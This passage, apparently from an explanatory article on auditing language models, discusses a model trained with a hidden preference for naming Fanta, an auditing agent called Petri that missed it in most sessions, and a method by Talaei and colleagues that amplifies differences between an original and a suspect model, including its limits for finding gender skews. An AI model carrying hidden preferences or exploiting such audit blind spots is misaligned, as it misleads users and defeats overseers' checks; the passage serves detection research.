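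The Fanta model named Fanta in half of its answers to questions about soft drinks. Petri missed this in two thirds of sessions, even though the agents knew they were looking for a hidden preference. A rise in the male share of doctors from 50 to 70 percent would probably be harder to detect, because it is a much less noticeable change than a brand starting to appear in half the answers.

The last column of the table shows the effect of Talaei and colleagues' method for amplifying a hidden preference. They attach a trainable component to the original model and train it to imitate the suspect model's token probabilities on unrelated prompts. The component is too small to copy everything, so it mainly learns the strongest consistent difference between the models, which then becomes more obvious in the text. If the method raised the male share from 70 to 95 percent, an agent could notice the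 skew in a few batches of five.

Nobody has shown that the method of Talaei and colleagues would reveal a gender skew. It needs the original model and the suspect model's probabilities, and it amplifies only what changed between the two models, so it wouldn't reveal a skew that the original already had. Talaei and colleagues leave demographic stereotypes to future work because these may consist of many small differences that the method's small component can't capture.
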